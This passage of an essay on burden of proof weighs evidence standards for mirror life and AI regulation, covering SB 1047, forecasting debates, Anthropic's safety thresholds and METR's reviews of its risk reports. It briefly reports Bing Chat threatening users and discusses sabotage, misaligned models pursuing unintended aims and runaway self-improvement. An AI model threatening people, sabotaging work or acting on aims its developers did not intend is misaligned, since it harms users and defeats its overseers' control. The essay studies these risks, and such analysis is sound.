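Researchers can investigate that disagreement without making a mirror organism. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 article on mirror bacteria, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. Because the chemistry is symmetrical, their growth would indicate how well mirror bacteria might grow on ordinary nutrients. With such experiments, researchers could in principle meet the burden Adamala and colleagues propose, though evidence about nutrients alone would not be enough.

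People who disagree about the danger can still agree on much of what to do. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, and several American funders have ruled out funding work towards them. The remaining dispute is mostly about earlier steps. Kate Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, while Zhu wants to make one because it could speed up the search for medicines. Banning mirror ribosomes would therefore sacrifice more potential medical benefit than banning only mirror cells, so it needs a stronger justification.

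### How far AI resembles these cases

The physicists could rule out the disasters they studied because settled theories limited the worst case. For example, nitrogen nuclei cannot react more often than they collide. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how much a better AI system can speed up AI research.

Rapid self-improvement has something like a safety factor, which is the growth in the research needed for each doubling of ability, divided by the growth in the systems' capacity to do research. In the earlier examples, this ratio was 0.75 when progress accelerated and 1.5 when it slowed. Researchers can try to measure it, but a reassuring result today would not be enough, because the ratio could fall as the systems improve. The safety factor for the atmosphere fell as the temperature rose, so the physicists had to calculate it for every temperature, not only for those they could already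 produce.

AI also lacks a natural precedent as good as cosmic rays, which had already produced collisions more energetic than the collider's. People's experience of AI comes from systems weaker than the ones they worry about. Human scientists have long built tools that speed up science without causing a runaway process, but they are a weaker precedent because they can't be copied a million times overnight. Mirror life has no known precedent either, though Zhu suggests that mirror organisms may always have existed unnoticed. Finding some would be reassuring about mirror life, just as the survival of old stars is reassuring about colliders.

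A danger is easier to rule out when its mechanism is well defined, because it is enough to show that one necessary step can't happen. Self-improvement is fairly well defined, since it requires AI systems to do research that leads to better AI systems. The harm that might follow is much less well defined, so an argument that rules out one route to disaster leaves others open. The calculation about nitrogen, by contrast, covered nearly every way the air might burn.

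Without these advantages, arguments about AI are much more likely to be flawed than arguments about colliders, whether they are alarming or reassuring. Suppose someone would put the risk of an AI disaster at 1% before hearing any argument. An alarming argument gives a figure of 10% and a reassuring one gives 0.01%, and each has an even chance of being flawed. Hearing only the first should leave her at 5.5%, and hearing only the second at about 0.5%. In both cases, the chance of a flaw keeps her estimate closer to 1% than the argument's own figure.

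*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that concern about AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny, and that decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise expert judgments. This fairly defends using rough figures, but it makes the starting estimate more important. Starting from 1%, she still puts the risk above the 0.2% at which the cheaper precaution breaks even, even after accepting the reassuring argument. If she had started at 0.1%, the same argument would have left her at about 0.06%, and she should decline the precaution.

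## Who must show what in AI regulation and company safety rules

Physicists could rule out a collider disaster before anyone switched the machine on. Nobody has an equally strong argument that advanced AI will or will not cause a disaster, so governments and AI companies have to choose rules on weaker evidence. Since 2024, much of the debate about how strong that evidence should be has taken place under the label "evidence-based AI policy".

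### Newsom's veto

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of very large AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California law might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

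These statements are compatible if he wanted evidence of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, rather than of harm they have already done. He asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis", and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to produce one. But he did not say what result would justify a bill like SB 1047, so its supporters had no stated standard of proof to meet.

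Newsom's other main objection was that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, so it would burden large models used for harmless work and miss small ones that might be just as dangerous. More evidence of catastrophic risk would not have answered this objection.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. Their involvement suggests the bill was competently written, but Newsom had asked for the evidence itself. Wiener argued more persuasively that the veto left AI companies with only voluntary commitments, which nobody can enforce.

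Li was also one of seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, who made a more careful case for a high standard in a 2024 article. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the article's central claim that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". On this view, more burdensome rules need stronger evidence. Sunstein similarly suggests that weak evidence might justify research, while stronger evidence might justify regulation.

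Bommasani's group also wants governments to look at marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do without it. A model that repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds very little risk. The trial with novices measured marginal risk, because both groups had internet access.

### Can a government use a probability of extinction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want a high standard of evidence for restricting AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that no existing estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction is good enough to justify restrictions.

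"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is much like extinction by AI. Another is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress. The third is to offer a personal judgement and point to a record of accurate forecasts.

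Estimates of AI risk differ widely. In a tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters spend months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so low that they look like zero on the published graph.

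Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record in other subjects would not help, because people can overestimate rare events without anyone noticing. They imagine two forecasters who predict events of every probability from 0 to 100%. One always gives the correct probability, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently from the scores which forecaster was better.

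That figure is so large because the total score mixes the few rare events with all the common ones. A tester could instead look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about 10 out of 2,000 would happen instead of the 20 she predicted. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap. Since one event in a hundred is this rare, the tester would need about 200,000 forecasts to get 2,000 of them. But nobody can collect 2,000 events that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection that good forecasters have no relevant record still holds.

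Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore place the "burden of evidence" on those who want restrictions and do not require opponents to prove that the risk is small. Like the presumption of innocence, this rule is about how a government may treat people, and it gives no reason to believe that the risk is small.

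A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about extinction risk when they say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" it. People sometimes know whether a policy will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor could defend their claim on that basis, but someone who favours restrictions could use the same defence.

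Unreliable estimates also matter less when a precaution is cheap. The cheaper precaution in the earlier example breaks even at a risk of 0.2%. Both medians from the tournament are above that, so the typical expert and the typical superforecaster could agree to it even though their estimates differ eightfold. They would disagree about a precaution that costs five times as much, which breaks even at 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor propose the stricter rule that governments should choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". The same rule would exclude fire insurance, since it isn't worth buying if the risk of fire is negligible.

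### Where the evidence comes from

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the current evidence is a biased sample and that waiting for more can stop people from collecting it.

Part of the bias comes from companies, which choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers could not learn from the failure. Companies also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

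Casper and colleagues point out that the 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors did not mention that five of the seventeen had ties to AI companies. The group later added a general notice about unlisted affiliations.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can check whether a model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the model may still associate the group with worse jobs in ways that few tests would catch. Many tests of how harmless a model is mostly measure how capable it is.

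Casper and colleagues discuss only biases that would hide harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe others that would exaggerate it. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These lists don't show which biases are larger, but a lack of public evidence means little when the only people who could have found it had reasons to keep quiet or not to look.

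The law can discourage companies from investigating the dangers of their own products. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may create evidence for a later lawsuit against the company. A company with no duty to study a danger may therefore be safer in court if it never writes the danger down. A government that waits for evidence before imposing any duty may then wait a very long time.

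### Tobacco and Challenger

Casper and colleagues support their case with history. They print three similar-sounding appeals for more evidence and ask readers to guess who wrote them. The appeals come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

Saying "we need more evidence" about cigarettes in 1965 was wrong because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, based on studies of large numbers of people who had already fallen ill. Nobody had comparable evidence of AI catastrophes in 2024, so the same statement can be a fair description of what people know about AI even if it was a bad excuse about cigarettes. Such examples are also a biased sample, like the famous mistaken denials of flight and nuclear power,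 since few people remember a company that asked for more evidence and turned out to be right.

Tobacco is a better example of why it matters who must act when proof is missing. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company play down the danger of smoking and later regretted it. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Cigarette makers gained from delay because they could keep selling in the meantime. But a demand for proof doesn't always delay regulation. Regulators require proof that a new drug works before a company may sell it, so the demand delays the company rather than the government.

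The other comparison is with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues say this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings, and that a "myopic focus on empirical evidence" could lead to a similar disaster with AI.

Nine successes in nine attempts were never strong evidence of safety. By the method used earlier for failed tests, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. The warnings were evidence too, so people who weighed everything they knew would have had good reason not to launch. Engineers from the company that built the boosters told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been expected, the night before, to prove the launch was unsafe. Challenger is therefore a good argument for reading evidence properly and for making the people who want to launch show that it is safe,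 but it gives little support for acting without evidence.

### Rules that produce evidence

Despite their slogans, the two sides partly agree. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because many of these produce the missing evidence.

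They list fifteen such measures. For example, developers could be required to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. The law could also protect employees who report violations. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted their proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

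Bommasani's group made overlapping proposals in 2025, including more testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company argued for a stronger version.

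The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The dilemma is sharpest for risks such as losing control of AI systems, where the evidence is partial and experts make very different predictions. These rules ease the dilemma because a duty to report is a small enough burden to justify on partial evidence.

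Disclosure has downsides, however. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible because it amounts to a few companies possibly doing unnecessary paperwork. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of its research on the grounds that the redacted evidence could help other developers go faster. If the danger is rapid self-improvement, publishing how to achieve it could make it more likely. Showing such evidence only to a regulator or an independent assessor avoids most of this risk, though the public then has to trust them.

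Evidence also does not determine when a government should act on it. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, recommends if-then commitments, in which people agree beforehand that a developer must take certain precautions if its model has a certain capability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer might have to keep users from getting that advice and terrorists from stealing the model. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can still agree on the plan, and if it never appears, the developer has had to do little beyond planning and testing.

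According to Transformer, SB 1047 would have required companies to write such commitments and keep them, but let the companies decide what the commitments said. If so, the bill was much closer to a process rule than to a ban, and justifying it required less evidence than its critics demanded.

Transformer recommends setting up the framework early, because a law that takes two years to pass may come too late if lawmakers start work on it only when a model reaches the threshold. But an if-then commitment can still fail if nobody has decided what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

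### What "cannot rule out" commits a company to

When test results are inconclusive, the burden of proof can determine whether a company has to add safeguards to a model. Suppose that tests leave a company unsure whether its model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company's rule requires safeguards only once tests show that the model can help, it may release the model without them. It has to add them if the rule instead requires safeguards unless tests show that the model *cannot* help.

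In May 2025 Anthropic applied the second rule to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as if it could. Both companies took on a prudential burden without claiming that their models were dangerous, for a harm so large that a fairly small chance of it could justify filters and tighter security.

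"Cannot rule out" has no definite meaning until a company states how large an effect it is worried about and what chance of that effect it will accept. A company worried only that AI would triple novices' success rate could have counted the laboratory trial as a pass, but a company worried about a doubling could not.

If a company accepts no risk, no test can satisfy its safety rule, which becomes a permanent requirement like Yampolskiy's demand for proof of safety. If the company decides how much risk is acceptable after seeing the test results, the rule hardly constrains it.

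A company that adopts the rule should keep the safeguards until it has positive evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a second inconclusive test does not count. It should also expect to apply the safeguards to more capable successors. If it uses the rule for one danger but not for another that is just as serious, it should explain why.

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

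The judgement about the higher threshold is an inability argument, so it needs much stronger evidence than the decision to add safeguards did. That evidence is also harder to get, because researchers can watch novices try harmless laboratory tasks but cannot responsibly ask experts to invent a new weapon to see whether AI helps. They have to use substitute tasks, and someone then has to argue that a model that fails those would also fail at the real task.

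The company that has to meet these standards also writes them. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. A company may have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, such as old wording that was impossible to test. Outsiders can check for bad reasons by asking whether any existing model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

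The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes a larger change to what happens when the company cannot meet its burden of giving enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" in that case. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and argues that Anthropic can do more to raise industry safety standards if it stays at the frontier.

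Amodei's argument is reasonable if competitors would carry on, because a pause by one company might prevent very little harm. But a burden of proof needs a default that applies when nobody meets it. Without a commitment to slow down or stop, a company that fails to show that its models are safe may face embarrassment or pressure, but it can continue. Its duty is then closer to a duty to report. Amodei's reason for the change also supports a law, since a law could bind the competitors too.

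### METR's two verdicts

Outside reviewers can judge whether a company has met its burden of proof, as METR did for Anthropic several times in 2026. Its reviewers repeatedly reached different verdicts on the risk and on the evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low" but found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on people having used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour but, like Challenger's nine successful flights, weak evidence against a rare disaster. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk by automating AI research. METR agreed with the conclusion but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

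In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

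They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Similarly, an inspector might find the calculations for a footbridge's steel poor but still call the bridge safe because only walkers use it. He would have to reassess it if somebody proposed to drive lorries across it.

A hypothetical example shows how far the two verdicts can differ. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that a model is badly misaligned. She thinks the company's methods would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time if the model were fine and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.95, or about 0.84, so a reassuring report lowers her probability only to about 8.6%. If a misaligned model with these abilities would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is about 0.09%, which she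 could reasonably call low. If the next model's greater abilities raised that chance to 50%, an equally reassuring report would leave the risk at about 4.3%.

The reassuring verdict matters more when a government is deciding what to do about the July models, but the critical verdict matters more when it is deciding how to regulate later ones. The weakness in the evidence will remain after models no longer have the same limits.

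Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review, which they based only on Anthropic's internal report, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A right of veto still makes a favourable verdict somewhat weaker evidence, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks, though it does not weaken published criticism in the same way.

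In November METR returned to automated AI research, which rapid self-improvement requires. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That would be enough to require action if a company had to act whenever it could not rule out a crossing, but not if it had to act only once somebody had shown one.

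### Three answers from Washington

Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, though he opposes a general pause. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the legislation he wants. The leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

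Under this plan, the developer must produce evidence and outsiders check it, which suits a case where the developer holds most of the information. How much protection the plan gives depends on what the government must show before it can block a training run. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin had criticised an earlier draft bill from Anthropic for seeming to set an "enormously high bar" for the government. An inconclusive assessment could be enough to stop the run if the bar is low, but not if it is high.

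The waiting period would apply without anyone having to prove anything, and it would slow development proportionally more when the danger is greater. If a company takes a year between models, an extra 90 days lengthens the cycle by about a quarter. If AI has shortened the cycle to a month, the same wait makes it about four times as long. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen should therefore expect the rule to be a relatively small burden, while those who fear it should expect the rule to slow it considerably.

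ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeals for a slowdown with METR's finding that his own company has sped up. The contrast may be a reason to doubt that Anthropic will slow down voluntarily, but not a reason to think that a rule binding every company would be bad.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 and not yet law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to *Reason* magazine. Supporters would have to persuade Congress once. After that, disputes would be about whether a system had the banned traits, and a developer would gain little by showing that the system was safe.

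A ban of this kind resembles the proposed ban on mirror bacteria, but people might give up far more, since nobody knows how many of advanced AI's benefits they could get without the systems the Act would forbid. Its supporters therefore need to show a higher probability of disaster than supporters of Amodei's plan do, or show that the ban would prevent much more of the harm. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban would sacrifice less, but lawmakers would have to specify how much AI systems may help with AI research, since they already do part of that work.

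David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself, as Axios reported in December. Casper and colleagues, in discussing tobacco, have the opposite suspicion, of companies that ask for delay rather than rules. A company could profit from either, so its motives are a reason to check its arguments but don't establish which policy is better.

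The claim of regulatory capture is also separate from the claim that AI is dangerous, and both could be true. Anyone who alleges capture should show how the plan would favour established companies. It plausibly could, because a newcomer with one model may find it harder than Anthropic would to afford assessments and resident evaluators. If that is the problem, lawmakers could pay for the evaluators with public funds or scale the fees to revenue. Rejecting the plan would leave the burden of proof on people who say that AI is dangerous, while the companies kept most of the evidence.
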